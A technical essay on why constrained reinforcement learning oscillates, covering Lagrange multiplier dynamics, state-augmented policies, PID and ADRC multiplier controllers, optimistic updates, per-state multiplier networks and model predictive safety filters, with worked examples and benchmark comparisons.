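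The blog post demonstrates this with one state and two actions, where the agent must take the less rewarding action at least half the time. When the multiplier changed slowly and the policy quickly, the probability of that action kept swinging between 0 and 1. According to the post, nearly all constrained learning papers that separate the two speeds make the multiplier the slow one. When the policy was the slow one, it settled at one half, but only after long oscillations. Damped multiplier updates and methods designed to make the final policy converge are also meant to reach that intermediate point.

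### The monitoring problem

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a small problem in which a fixed weighting of the rewards does not help. An agent moves between three places, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of R1 and R2, and otherwise as much time as possible at R0.

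These limits are minimums, so the multipliers act as bonuses. Apart from a constant, the weighted reward is 1 for each step at R0, λ₁ for each step at R1 and λ₂ for each step at R2. The best policy depends on the two multipliers as follows.

| Multipliers | Best policy | Share of time at R0, R1, R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1, λ₁ larger | Go back and forth between R0 and R1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| Both below 1, λ₂ larger | Go back and forth between R0 and R2 | ½, 0, ½ |
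| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay at R1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stay at R2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Both exactly 1 | Every policy ties | Any possible split |

Each of the first four policies spends no time at R1 or no time at R2. Policies also tie along the borders between these ranges, but none of the tied policies meets both requirements while spending a third of its time at R0. The solution is among the best policies only when both multipliers are exactly 1. Every place then gives the same weighted reward, so all policies score equally and the reward can't be used to choose between them.

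Yet the agent can solve the problem simply by tossing a fair coin at each place to choose between the two available moves. In the long run, it then spends a third of its time in each place. No policy can do better, because R1 and R2 must together take up at least two thirds of the time.

Fixed multipliers also did badly in a larger problem. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, trained 414 policies to manage the electricity use of buildings, each with a different fixed pair of multipliers. Average consumption from the grid had to stay below 27 per cent of peak demand, and postponed demand could not keep growing. Only seven pairs produced policies that met both requirements. Fixed multipliers can therefore work in some problems, and a finer search might have found more such pairs,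 but an engineer could not have learned from the training which pairs to try.

### Multipliers as policy inputs

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address the problem by keeping the multipliers after training and making them an input to the policy, alongside the state. During training, the algorithm draws multipliers at random and uses them to weight the agent's rewards. This is ordinary unconstrained reinforcement learning, and it produces a single network with a good policy for every setting of the multipliers.

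The multipliers then change while the trained policy runs. Time is divided into epochs of T₀ steps. The multipliers stay constant during an epoch, and at its end the controller updates each one:

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η · (cᵢ − r̄ᵢ)),

where cᵢ is the required average, r̄ᵢ is the average achieved during the epoch and η is the step size. If the agent has spent too little time at R1, λ₁ rises until staying at R1 becomes the best policy. As long as the multiplier does not reach zero, it is a running total of how far the agent has fallen behind, multiplied by η.

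In their demonstration, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues used ten-step epochs and a step size of 0.5. With these settings, the update can produce the following cycle, if we ignore the step or so that the agent needs to travel at the start of an epoch.

| Epoch | λ₁ | λ₂ | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.96 | Goes back and forth between R0 and R2 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.88 | Goes back and forth between R0 and R1 |
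| 3 | 0.88 | 1.04 | Stays at R2 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.71 | Stays at R1 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.88 | Goes back and forth between R0 and R2 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.79 | Goes back and forth between R0 and R1 |

The multipliers then return to their epoch 1 values, and the cycle repeats. No single epoch meets both requirements, but over all six epochs the agent spends exactly a third of its time in each place.

A theorem covers the general case. It assumes that

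- the agent uses a policy that is truly optimal for the current multipliers,
- some policy meets every requirement with room to spare,
- each reward differs from its required average by at most B at any step, and
- the average over an epoch is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average.

Under these assumptions, the long-run averages meet all the requirements with probability 1, and the expected average reward is within η·B²/2 of the best possible. In the monitoring problem B is 2/3, so a step size η of 0.5 guarantees a gap of at most 0.11, compared with a best possible reward of 0.33. The proof treats B as a bound on both differences combined, which would raise the limit on the gap to 0.14. The guarantee is quite loose at this step size, and a smaller one would tighten it but make the multipliers respond more slowly.

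The theorem applies to the whole sequence of actions, not to any single policy along the way. An engineer who stopped the updates and kept the current policy would get only one row of the table. The same is true of ordinary training with a learned multiplier, which alternates similarly but with a lag. In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' experiment with ordinary training, λ₁ passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts (short runs of the policy), but the policy did not switch until about 390,000 because it had to relearn the other behaviour. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, so the temporary violations were larger. A policy that takes the multiplier as an input can switch at the next epoch.

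The epoch length T₀ acts like a dwell time, because the agent cannot change policy until the epoch ends, although Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do not describe it this way. They want long epochs so that each average reflects the policy that produced it. T₀ does not limit how often the action changes within an epoch, and in epoch 1 the agent moves on every step. Longer epochs also lengthen the gaps between visits. With T₀ = 1,000, the cycle in the table would leave R1 unvisited for about 1,000 steps at a time, with the same long-run averages.

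A recent design limits switching with a separate timer. In *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications*, Ko, Jeong and Hong (2026) trained a policy to save energy by switching off mobile network cells while keeping the average share of users with poor service below a limit. The policy takes as input a multiplier that the system updates from the measured service. Each cell must also stay on or off for a minimum time, which caps the number of switches however the multiplier moves. In simulation, the system kept service within 0.005 of its target without retraining in all 20 pairings with separately trained load-balancing programs. Ko and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in switching when they let the multiplier vary, but this doesn't rule out a small increase. Because the timer was always present, the result also doesn't show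 how much switching the multiplier would cause without it.

### Coins, rotas and averaged policies

Alternation is only one way to carry out a mixture. Another is to average the policies that the multipliers produce:

π̄ = (π(λ₁) + π(λ₂) + … + π(λ_K)) / K,

where the subscripts now number the epochs. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that this gives the right long-run behaviour in principle but is hard to do with neural networks. Averaging the networks' parameters does not average their behaviour, and storing every network from a long training run is impractical.

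An agent can get the right averages by drawing one of the policies at random and following it for a long time before drawing again. Averaging the policies' action probabilities in each place would give the wrong result. In the cycle above, only one of the six policies stays at R1 once it gets there, so the averaged policy would stay with probability 1/6, and likewise at R2. The agent would then spend 45 per cent of its time at R0 and only 27 per cent at each of R1 and R2, which breaks both requirements.

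The correct method weights each policy by the time it spends in the state in question. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the general formula, in which the probability of an action in a state is the fraction of visits to that state on which the agent took the action. Over the six epochs, the agent spends 20 steps at R1 and chooses to stay on 10 of them, so the probability of staying is one half, the same as for the fair coin.

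A random policy is compact and needs no memory, but its behaviour is irregular. After the coin-tossing agent leaves R1 for R0, there is about a 9 per cent chance that it does not return to R1 in its next ten moves. An agent that follows a rota, repeating R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2, also spends a third of its time in each place but is never away from R1 for more than four steps. However, it has to remember where it is in the sequence.

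Random policies can also be hard to justify to the people they affect. The blog post points out that if chance decides what a website shows a customer or how a car drives, it becomes harder to explain a particular outcome and hold someone accountable for it. But requiring a deterministic policy without memory can give up a lot of reward, and even checking whether such a policy can meet the limits is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* offers a compromise for discounted problems by using optimal policies in which the number of constraints limits the amount of randomness over a whole run.

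Alternation driven by a multiplier has a different advantage in that it corrects itself. If R1 became harder to reach, a fixed coin or rota would keep falling short. The multiplier would rise until the agent made up the time, provided the trained policy still worked under the new conditions.

### Limits that apply at every moment

All these mixtures work only if the limit applies to an average. In the two-state example, every move from left to right loses a point of safety. The mixture can include some of these moves only because runs that start on the right gain points that offset the losses. If every run started on the left, the agent would have to stay put every time.

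This conflicts with Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds that the rest of an optimal plan must itself be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that limits on expected frequencies can produce a unique optimal policy that violates the principle. Limits on the long-run frequencies of each individual run do not cause this violation. *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* shows that if total cost must stay under a cap on virtually every run, the problem becomes a standard one without a constraint. Such problems have deterministic optimal policies, so no mixture is needed, although the agent may have to track its accumulated cost.

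When a limit applies at every moment, one period can't make up for another. If R1 held a gauge that someone must check at least every five steps, the rota would pass but the six-epoch cycle would fail, even though its average is perfect. If R2 were a place the agent must never enter, no mixture that includes R2 would be acceptable. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues make the same distinction when they explain why average limits suit an electricity grid, where brief spikes in demand are tolerable.

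### The Recursive Constraints example

Requiring safety in every state can itself cause a cycle. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, look for deterministic policies that keep the probability of failure below a threshold θ in each state. In their example, the agent has a choice only in state s¹, where it chooses left or right. It moves in the chosen direction with probability p = 0.7 and in the other direction otherwise. Moving left leads to failure, while moving right leads to state s², from which the agent returns to s¹ with probability 0.7 and otherwise reaches the goal. The agent loses one point per step, discounted by γ = 0.95, and failure ends the run quickly, so choosing left always scores better. The threshold is θ = 0.85.

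Suppose the current policy is to go right at s¹. The learner estimates that going left once, then right on every later visit, has a risk of 0.82. This is under the threshold, so the learner switches to left. But the new policy goes left on every visit, which raises the risk to 0.89, above the threshold. Going right once and then left has a risk of 0.73, so the learner switches back. The estimate for left is then 0.82 again, and the cycle repeats forever.

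At each switch, the learner correctly calculates the effect of changing its action once, but then makes that change on every visit, so neither policy is stable. A random policy that goes left on about 82 per cent of visits would solve the problem, because its risk is exactly 0.85. Lee and colleagues rule out random policies because they want policies that people can explain.

Lee and colleagues instead forbid an action permanently once it has failed the safety test under any policy, even if it later passes, so the learner can switch away from it but never back. In the example, left fails at the second iteration, and the learner settles on right. The result is more cautious than necessary, with a final risk of 0.59 when the limit allows 0.85. Early estimates can also be badly wrong, and a permanent ban would lock in those errors. They therefore build up the constraints from short time horizons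 to longer ones, starting with the risk on the next step, which doesn't depend on the policy.

On a larger grid with a cliff, ordinary value iteration kept switching policies for thresholds around 0.8 and rated unsafe policies as safe. The version with memory avoided both problems. These are small problems with a known model, so the results show that the cycle exists but not how common it is with neural networks. Lee and colleagues warn that the cycle may be hard to notice, because some training settings make it look like ordinary random variation.

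### Chattering in approximate policy iteration

Learners can also cycle between policies when there is no constraint. Policy iteration alternates between estimating the long-run value of each state under the current policy and switching to the greedy policy, which takes the action with the best estimated value. It converges to an optimal policy when the values are exact, but Bertsekas (2018) explains in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it may cycle when they are approximate. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) gives a small example with a choice between left and right. The value estimates for the left policy make right look better, and vice versa, so the learner alternates forever.

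Bertsekas explains the cycle with the greedy partition. The learner stores its value estimates as a list of parameters, and each setting of the parameters has a greedy policy. The partition divides the parameter space into regions, one for each greedy policy. A cycle occurs when evaluating one region's policy moves the parameters into a second region, and evaluating the second region's policy moves them back.

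Suppose there is one parameter, r. Policy A is greedy when r is negative, and evaluating it fully gives r = +1, while policy B is greedy when r is positive, and evaluating it fully gives r = −1. If the learner evaluates each policy fully, r jumps between +1 and −1. If it moves r only a tenth of the way towards the current policy's value before choosing a policy again, r soon stays within about 0.1 of zero, but the policy still flips on nearly every update. With ever smaller steps, r converges to zero while the policy keeps flipping, which Bertsekas calls "chattering". The boundary at r = 0 is an attracting surface like the limit on the rail, but it lies in parameter space and the switching happens during training.

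Unlike the alternation in the monitoring problem, this kind has no guarantee. Bertsekas points out that the policies in the cycle may all be poor and that there is often no way to check. If the value estimates are off by at most δ, the policies in the eventual cycle can fall short of the optimum by up to 2γδ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. If the policy converges, the bound improves to 2γδ/(1 − γ), which is 100 times smaller when γ = 0.99. He adds that these bounds are often pessimistic in practice.

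The mathematical cause of the oscillation is a loss of monotonicity, the property that raising the estimated cost of some states never lowers the estimate for another. Exact evaluation has this property, but some approximations fit the estimates with weights that can be negative, which breaks it. Bertsekas recommends aggregation, which groups similar states and uses only non-negative weights that add up to 1. This restores monotonicity, and the policy then converges.

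It isn't clear how much of this applies to large neural networks. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) studies how often greedy actions change as deep networks train. It argues that policy oscillation is an unlikely explanation for these changes, because the networks in its experiments should be able to represent the values fairly accurately. It also notes that many crossings between greedy regions don't affect performance. At a cost limit, though, the alternation would remain even with exact values, because the competing policies tie at λ*.

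## The Lagrange multiplier as a badly tuned controller

Tied policies at the optimal multiplier are one reason why training oscillates. The rule that adjusts the multiplier is another, and it can cause swings even in problems where no policies tie. After each policy update, training measures the average cost J_C and applies

λ ← (λ + K_I·(J_C − d))₊,

where K_I is the multiplier's learning rate and the subscript + turns a negative result into zero. Stooke and colleagues point out that this is integral control, one of the oldest methods in control engineering and one that overshoots easily.

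### Why cost and multiplier swing out of step

An integral controller's output is proportional to the sum of past errors. Here the error is J_C − d. As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus K_I times the sum of past overshoots and undershoots.

Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost has been above it for a hundred updates. When the cost falls back to 25, the sum stops growing but does not shrink, so the multiplier λ is at its highest just when no more correction is needed. The policy keeps getting more cautious, and λ starts to fall only once the cost drops below 25. Similarly, λ is at its lowest when the cost climbs back through 25. Each peak in λ comes a quarter of a cycle after a peak in cost, as in Stooke and colleagues' curves for the four-legged robot. The summing causes this lag, so more accurate cost measurements would not remove it.

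### Platt and Barr's oscillator

Platt and Barr worked out the mathematics in 1988 for neural networks that learn under constraints, and Stooke and colleagues repeat the derivation. Let x be a policy parameter, f(x) the quantity to minimise (the reward with its sign reversed) and g(x) = 0 the constraint. The parameter moves downhill on f + λg, while the multiplier grows at a rate α times the violation:

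ẋ = −f′(x) − λg′(x), λ̇ = αg(x).

A dot means a rate of change over training time. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

ẍ + (f″ + λg″)·ẋ + α·g·g′ = 0.

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term is the spring's force, which pulls x towards the constraint, and the middle term is friction, or damping. With many parameters, the bracket becomes the matrix ∇²f + λ∇²g. Platt and Barr proved that x converges to a point that satisfies the constraint if this matrix is positive definite, meaning that f + λg curves upwards in every direction. However, x may still oscillate many times before it converges.

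For example, let f = (a/2)(x − 2)² and g = x − 1. The best x without the constraint is 2, the constraint requires 1, and a is the curvature of f. The equation becomes

ẍ + aẋ + α(x − 1) = 0,

if we ignore the rule that λ cannot go below zero. The damping ratio is a/(2√α), and x oscillates whenever this is less than 1. With a = 0.2 and α = 1, the ratio is 0.1. Starting at rest from 2, x passes 1 and carries on to 0.27, an overshoot of about 73 per cent of the starting distance. It then swings back to 1.53, and a full cycle takes about 6.3 units of time. Clipping λ at zero would not affect the first swing, but it would lower the next peak to about 1.17.

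### Slow and fast multipliers

A smaller α gives a larger damping ratio, which is a reason to slow the multiplier down. But a slower multiplier also takes longer to respond to a violation. To see the trade-off, suppose x starts below the limit with λ = 0, as it might for an untrained agent that rarely gets near a hazard. Learning to earn reward then carries x up through the limit at a speed of 0.2. With clipping restored, the results are as follows.

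| Multiplier speed α | Damping ratio | Length of a cycle | Highest value of x (limit 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | No oscillation | 1.74 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.02 |

The slow multiplier produces one long, deep violation without oscillation, while the fast one produces shallow violations that keep recurring. Stooke and colleagues cite convergence proofs that rely on slow multipliers, and note that the agent may therefore go through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

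### Problems with no damping at all

If a = 0, the damping ratio is zero for every α, so x oscillates around the limit forever, however slowly the multiplier changes.

A CMDP has this form when we describe each policy by its occupancy measure, the share of discounted time that it spends on each combination of state and action. Expected reward is the sum of these shares, each multiplied by its reward, and expected cost is calculated the same way. Both are linear in these shares, so neither has curvature to damp the oscillation. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) treats the problem as a game in which the policy minimises a quantity that the multiplier maximises. In the simplest such game, one player chooses x to minimise xy and the other chooses y to maximise it. The solution is x = y = 0, but in continuous time the players circle it at a constant distance.

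Real training moves in finite steps, which makes the oscillations grow. Moskovitz and colleagues repeat a short proof that each step of size η multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 + η², so the players spiral outwards. With η = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 140 steps.

Reward and cost are not linear in a neural network's parameters, and their curvature may damp the motion in some directions and amplify it in others. The linear case still shows that engineers can't count on the task itself to provide damping.

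### PID control

Stooke and colleagues' remedy in 2020 was to add damping through the multiplier. In the worked example, let λ also respond to how fast the violation is changing:

λ̇ = αg + βġ.

The friction term then grows from a to a + β. With a = 0.2 and α = 1, choosing β = 1.8 raises the damping ratio to 1, which is critical damping. Starting at rest from 2, x now approaches 1 without passing it. The solution is unchanged because the new term vanishes once x stops moving.

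The full method is PID control, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. At each iteration it computes

- the error, Δ = J_C − d,
- the running total, I ← (I + Δ)₊, and
- the multiplier, λ = (K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·(J_C − previous J_C)₊)₊.

The proportional term (K_P) supplies the damping, since it starts to fall as soon as the cost does. The integral term removes persistent violations. The derivative term (K_D) is a simple form of prediction that raises λ when the cost is climbing, even before it reaches the limit. It does not respond to falling costs, so it never slows a recovery. Because measured costs are noisy, Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative terms over many iterations.

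They tested the method in Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated tasks. In each 1,000-step episode, a robot moves around an open arena towards a goal, which jumps to a new random place each time the robot reaches it. Hazards are placed randomly, often on the direct route. Touching one adds cost but may not slow the robot down, so the agent has to choose between reward and safety. The robots ranged from a simple moving point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. The baseline was the ordinary multiplier with the same learning algorithm, PPO.

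The ordinary multiplier overshot or oscillated in most Safety Gym tasks. On one task with the four-legged robot, Stooke and colleagues varied K_I over several orders of magnitude. As K_I rose, the oscillations became faster and smaller and eventually disappeared, which is roughly consistent with the table above, but reward also fell. For K_I above 0.0001, adding a proportional term reduced most of the oscillation to the level of the noise, and reward stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1. Across four tasks, with four training runs per setting, the proportional term reduced total violations for every K_I below about 0.1.

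The agent lost reward at high K_I because the weights in the policy update swung too widely. The update gives cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ) and reward the remaining weight. With K_I = 0.1, noise and small violations moved the cost weight from one extreme to the other, so the agent was often learning only about reward or only about cost. The multiplier was in effect acting as a switch, although the average cost looked steady. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady and the agent could learn about reward at every iteration.

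PID control still needs tuning. Stooke and colleagues chose the gains by hand and left a rigorous analysis of them to later work. They also showed that multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing every gain by ten, so gains that work on one task may be far too weak on another. They partly solved this by rescaling the cost gradient at each update to match the size of the reward gradient, which made training curves nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

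### The average policy and the last policy

Many convergence theorems for constrained learning prove only average-iterate convergence, meaning that the average of all the policies and multipliers from training approaches a solution. An engineer would deploy the current policy, so the relevant guarantee is last-iterate convergence, in which the current policy and multiplier themselves approach a solution. In a game like the one between policy and multiplier, standard theory guarantees average-iterate convergence if both players use "no-regret" rules, under which each player's average result approaches that of its best fixed choice in hindsight. Ordinary gradient steps with suitable step sizes qualify. But the policy and multiplier can circle a solution without getting closer to it, even when their average converges to it.

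Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The learning curve looked stable when averaged over several training runs, but in a single run the robot kept switching between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which earned no reward. Published learning curves can hide this oscillation because runs that swing at different times can average out to a smooth line.

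Averaging a network's parameters did not help, even in a problem with only two states.

ReLOAD's solution is to make both players "optimistic". Instead of the current gradient, each uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This is the current gradient plus its latest change, so in effect each player predicts that the change will continue. In the game xy, an ordinary step is always at right angles to the direction of the solution, while an optimistic step bends inwards. For the multiplier, the update becomes

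λ ← (λ + η·(2J_C − previous J_C − d))₊.

The policy does the same with its estimates of future reward and cost. The agent therefore has to keep a copy of its previous value network to compute both estimates on the same data.

Moskovitz and colleagues prove that one optimistic player is not enough for convergence, because in the game xy such a pair keeps circling. They suggest that this may be connected to the lack of a last-iterate guarantee for PID control, which changes only the multiplier. But the proof doesn't rule out convergence under PID control. An optimistic multiplier is a PID multiplier with K_P equal to K_I and no derivative term. Repeating the calculation with a larger K_P and small steps shows that the players spiral inwards, even though the policy's update is unchanged. Stooke and colleagues' main example used K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.01.

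When both players use optimistic updates, the last policy provably converges for any constant step size between 0 and ½. This guarantee suits deployment, but it holds only for exact updates of occupancy measures. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such guarantee for neural networks, where the problem is no longer convex.

The evidence for networks is therefore experimental. The ReLOAD paper tested its method on five simulated robot tasks with limits on height, speed or joint torque, using eight random seeds and two learning algorithms. The baselines included an ordinary multiplier, PID control and a multiplier fixed at its average learned value. ReLOAD had the highest final score in every case, measured as reward minus a weighted penalty for exceeding the limit. The two-legged robot learned to move forward on its knees, which met the height limit and still earned reward.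 The tasks were chosen because ordinary agents oscillate on them, so the results don't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

### Why extreme limits oscillate less

The choice of limit can also hide the problem. Suppose a policy's cost can range from 0 to B. If the limit is 0, the cost can never be below it, so the multiplier can only rise. Avoiding cost eventually dominates, and the policy settles. If the limit is B, the cost can never be above it, so the multiplier falls to zero and reward dominates. The multiplier doesn't reverse in either case. Swings require a limit between 0 and B, so that the cost can be above or below it.

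Moskovitz and colleagues found that earlier researchers had chosen extreme limits for a benchmark, the Real-World RL Suite, to avoid oscillations. A method can do well on such a benchmark without solving the oscillation problem. The two-legged robot likewise settled when its height limit was close to either end of the range.

### Comparisons since 2025

The more recent methods also rely on damping and prediction. They do not use hysteresis or dwell time, so their results are not evidence for or against either technique.

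Spoor and colleagues compared an ordinary multiplier, a PID multiplier and the best fixed value of λ on their eight tasks, with two cost limits per task and ten training runs for each combination. None of the three was consistently best. Among methods whose average cost met the limit, the ordinary multiplier earned the most reward in seven of the 16 cases, PID in six and the fixed value in two. In the remaining case, all three exceeded the limit. PID exceeded the limit in seven cases and the ordinary multiplier in four.

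This is weaker evidence against PID control than it seems. Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting, K_P = K_I = 0.0001 with no derivative term. With those gains, a cost of 10 above the limit adds only 0.001 to λ through the proportional term. In the oscillator equation, this term supplies a damping ratio proportional to K_P/√K_I, which is 0.01 here and 10 in Stooke and colleagues' main example. The two studies scaled cost differently, so the gap isn't exactly a thousandfold, but Spoor and colleagues' test had very little damping. Its scores also cover only the last 5 per cent of training, so they don't measure how much the cost swung before then.

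Spoor and colleagues' main explanation is that the trade-off between reward and cost differs between tasks and between limits on the same task. For a hopping robot, tightening the limit reduces reward a lot when the cost is below about 25, much less between 25 and 300, and a lot again above 300. In one navigation task, the trade-off was close to a straight line. The shape of the trade-off may also affect oscillation, although they did not test this. If x in the worked example stands for cost, a is the curvature of the trade-off, and a straight line means no damping.

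#### ADRC-Lagrangian

Zhang and colleagues use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which treats everything other than the multiplier that affects the cost, such as reward learning and noise, as one unknown disturbance. A component called an observer estimates the disturbance from recent costs, and the multiplier then cancels it. The method also replaces the fixed limit with a moving target that starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to d without overshooting, so the agent doesn't face a sudden large penalty early in training.

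If the target stays fixed, the update reduces to a PID controller. In practice, the full method adds a moving target and a rule that sets the observer's speed automatically from the cost curve. Both seem to reduce violations. On a navigation task with a racing car, 33 per cent of training episodes broke the limit with the full method, compared with 65 per cent without the moving target, 54 per cent without the automatic setting, and 79 per cent with PID control.

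The experiments compared ADRC with the ordinary and PID multipliers on three robots, using four tasks per robot, four learning algorithms and five random seeds. Zhang and colleagues report up to 74 per cent fewer violations, but that figure matches the result for a single setting on the racing-car task, the lowest value they tried for one of the gains. In the main comparison on the same task with the same algorithm, violations fell from 72 to 47 per cent of episodes, a reduction of about 35 per cent. With two of the algorithms, PPO and TRPO, ADRC had the fewest violations on nearly every task. Results with the other two were mixed. For instance, when the racing car was trained with DDPG on a button-pressing task, 85 per cent of episodes broke the limit with ADRC, against 76 per cent with the ordinary multiplier.

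Fewer violations also don't necessarily mean less oscillation, because an agent can break the limit less often by staying further below it. On the hopping robot with TRPO, ADRC cut the violation rate from 39 to 1 per cent, but the average cost fell from 24 to 12 and reward was 25 per cent lower. At least part of the drop in violations came from keeping further below the limit.

ADRC's theory addresses the lag directly. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if the observer is fast enough, its estimate of the disturbance is more accurate than an integral controller's at every frequency. The proof assumes a simplified model in which the disturbance changes at a bounded rate, and it doesn't show that the final policy is optimal.

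#### Scaling by the steepness of the constraint

A fixed amount of damping can be too strong in one part of training and too weak in another. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adjusts the correction according to how steeply the cost changes with the policy's parameters.

Let g be the amount by which cost exceeds the limit and ‖∇g‖ the steepness. If the cost were linear, the shortest step back to the limit would have length g/‖∇g‖. For a violation of 5, that length is 0.5 where the steepness is 10 and 5 where it is 1. An ordinary penalty instead pushes hardest where the slope is steepest and overshoot is most likely. CSPO adds a term to the training objective whose gradient is this shortest step, multiplied by a fraction between 0 and 1. The term is zero when the policy meets the limit, so it doesn't change the solutions of the original problem. An ordinary multiplier handles the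 long-term adjustment.

The extra term is a quadratic penalty, k·g²/2, with k adjusted for steepness. Stooke and colleagues had already noted that such penalties add damping much as a proportional term does. In the worked example, a penalty of 1.8·(x − 1)²/2 has exactly the same effect as β = 1.8. CSPO's version acts only above the limit, so it damps only half of each swing.

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine simulated tasks, using five random seeds and a cost limit of 25. On all four navigation tasks, CSPO earned the most reward of any method that met the limit, sometimes by a small margin. On the task where a point robot had to reach a series of goals, CSPO scored 23.8 and APPO, which uses a quadratic penalty without the steepness scaling, scored 23.1, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. On HalfCheetah, a running task, CSPO scored 2,008, while FOCOPS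 scored 2,871 and also met the limit.

PID control scored 6.4 on the point robot's task in this study. In Spoor and colleagues' experiments on the same kind of task with the same limit, it scored 24.7, but exceeded the limit by about 6. The training set-ups differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that PID results depend heavily on how researchers configure the method.

For a simulated humanoid, CSPO took an average of 2.3 rounds of training to return to the limit where the cost was flat and 6.2 where it was steep. It is slower there by design, because it takes smaller steps to avoid overshooting. The method relies on accurate estimates of the cost gradient, and Belouadah and colleagues warn that these may be noisy when costs are rare or change abruptly. One of their convergence results also guarantees only that some policy within a round of updates is close to a stationary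 point, where small changes bring no further improvement, and that policy may not be the last one.

### A separate multiplier for every state

A limit that applies in every state needs a multiplier for every state. A continuous state space has infinitely many states, so researchers use a second neural network to output the multiplier for each one. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this makes the oscillation worse. When the network raises the multiplier in a dangerous state, it also tends to raise it in similar states that are safe. And once the policy learns to avoid a dangerous area, the network gets less training data from that area and may lose the penalty it had learned there, so the agent can drift back in.

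Their method, ALaM, makes two changes. The first is a quadratic penalty, which responds to a violation immediately while the multipliers are still catching up. The penalty factor ρ increases, up to a maximum, whenever violations remain too large. The second change concerns how the multiplier network learns. Gradient steps on the network's parameters can change its outputs by quite different amounts from those that the multiplier rule prescribes. ALaM instead calculates the correct new value for each state,

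target = max(λ(s) + ρ·F(s), 0),

where F(s) measures future violations starting from state s, and trains the network to reproduce these targets. The network updates only once every fixed number of policy steps. This looks a little like a dwell time, but it only slows the multipliers down so that the policy can adapt to them, and they can still reverse at every update.

In experiments with SAC, the paper reports better safety, higher reward and steadier training than existing methods. It also proves that the multipliers converge and that any policy to which training converges is optimal. But the proof assumes that the networks can represent every function exactly, that each round finds the best policy for the current multipliers, and that reward is concave and the violation measure convex in the policy. Deep reinforcement learning generally meets none of these assumptions.

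Another feature of the version that Zhang, Yang and colleagues implemented should reduce oscillation. Its F(s) is the expected discounted cost from state s onwards, which cannot be negative, and the limit is zero, so the target for a state's multiplier can never be lower than the multiplier's current value. This is the extreme limit that Moskovitz and colleagues describe, applied to every state at once. With exact calculations the multipliers could never fall, so any remaining swings must come from the networks' errors, such as the forgetting and spillover between states that the paper describes.

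## When a safety filter and a policy work against each other

A learned multiplier usually acts only during training, whereas a safety filter acts at run time. Even a smooth, fully trained policy can oscillate with its filter, because the policy keeps steering the system toward the limit and the filter keeps steering it away.

The crudest filters replace an unsafe action with a fixed fallback, such as full reverse. If the policy keeps steering toward the boundary, control can switch rapidly between the policy and the fallback, making the machine chatter along the boundary in a sliding mode. Many other filters change the action as little as possible, but they can cause chattering too.

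### Model predictive safety filters

A model predictive safety filter uses a model of the machine to plan H steps ahead. At each time step, it looks for the sequence of actions u₀, u₁, …, u_{H−1} that solves

minimise ‖π(x) − u₀‖²
subject to every predicted state and action staying within its limits, and the last predicted state lying in a terminal set.

Here x is the current state and π(x) is the policy's proposal. The terminal set is a region where a known backup controller can keep the machine safe forever, for instance by holding it still. The filter applies u₀, discards the rest of the plan and plans again at the next step. If a car's policy proposes full throttle too close to a wall, the filter applies the most throttle that still leaves room to stop.

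Once the filter has a valid plan, it will have one at every later step, because it can follow the rest of the old plan and then use the backup controller. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* proves this for models with a bounded error, where the filter predicts a set of possible states and keeps all of them within the limits. The proof guarantees that the limits hold, but not that the motion is smooth.

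Chattering can occur even with a perfect model. Suppose each action sets a cart's acceleration for one second, to a value between −1 and +1 metres per second squared. The cart starts at rest, 0.25 metres short of a limit at x = 0, and the policy always proposes +1, which accelerates it towards the limit. Over each second, an acceleration a changes the velocity v by a and the position by v + a/2.

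| Time (s) | Position (m) | Speed (m/s) | Policy proposes | Filter applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.5 | +1 | +1 |

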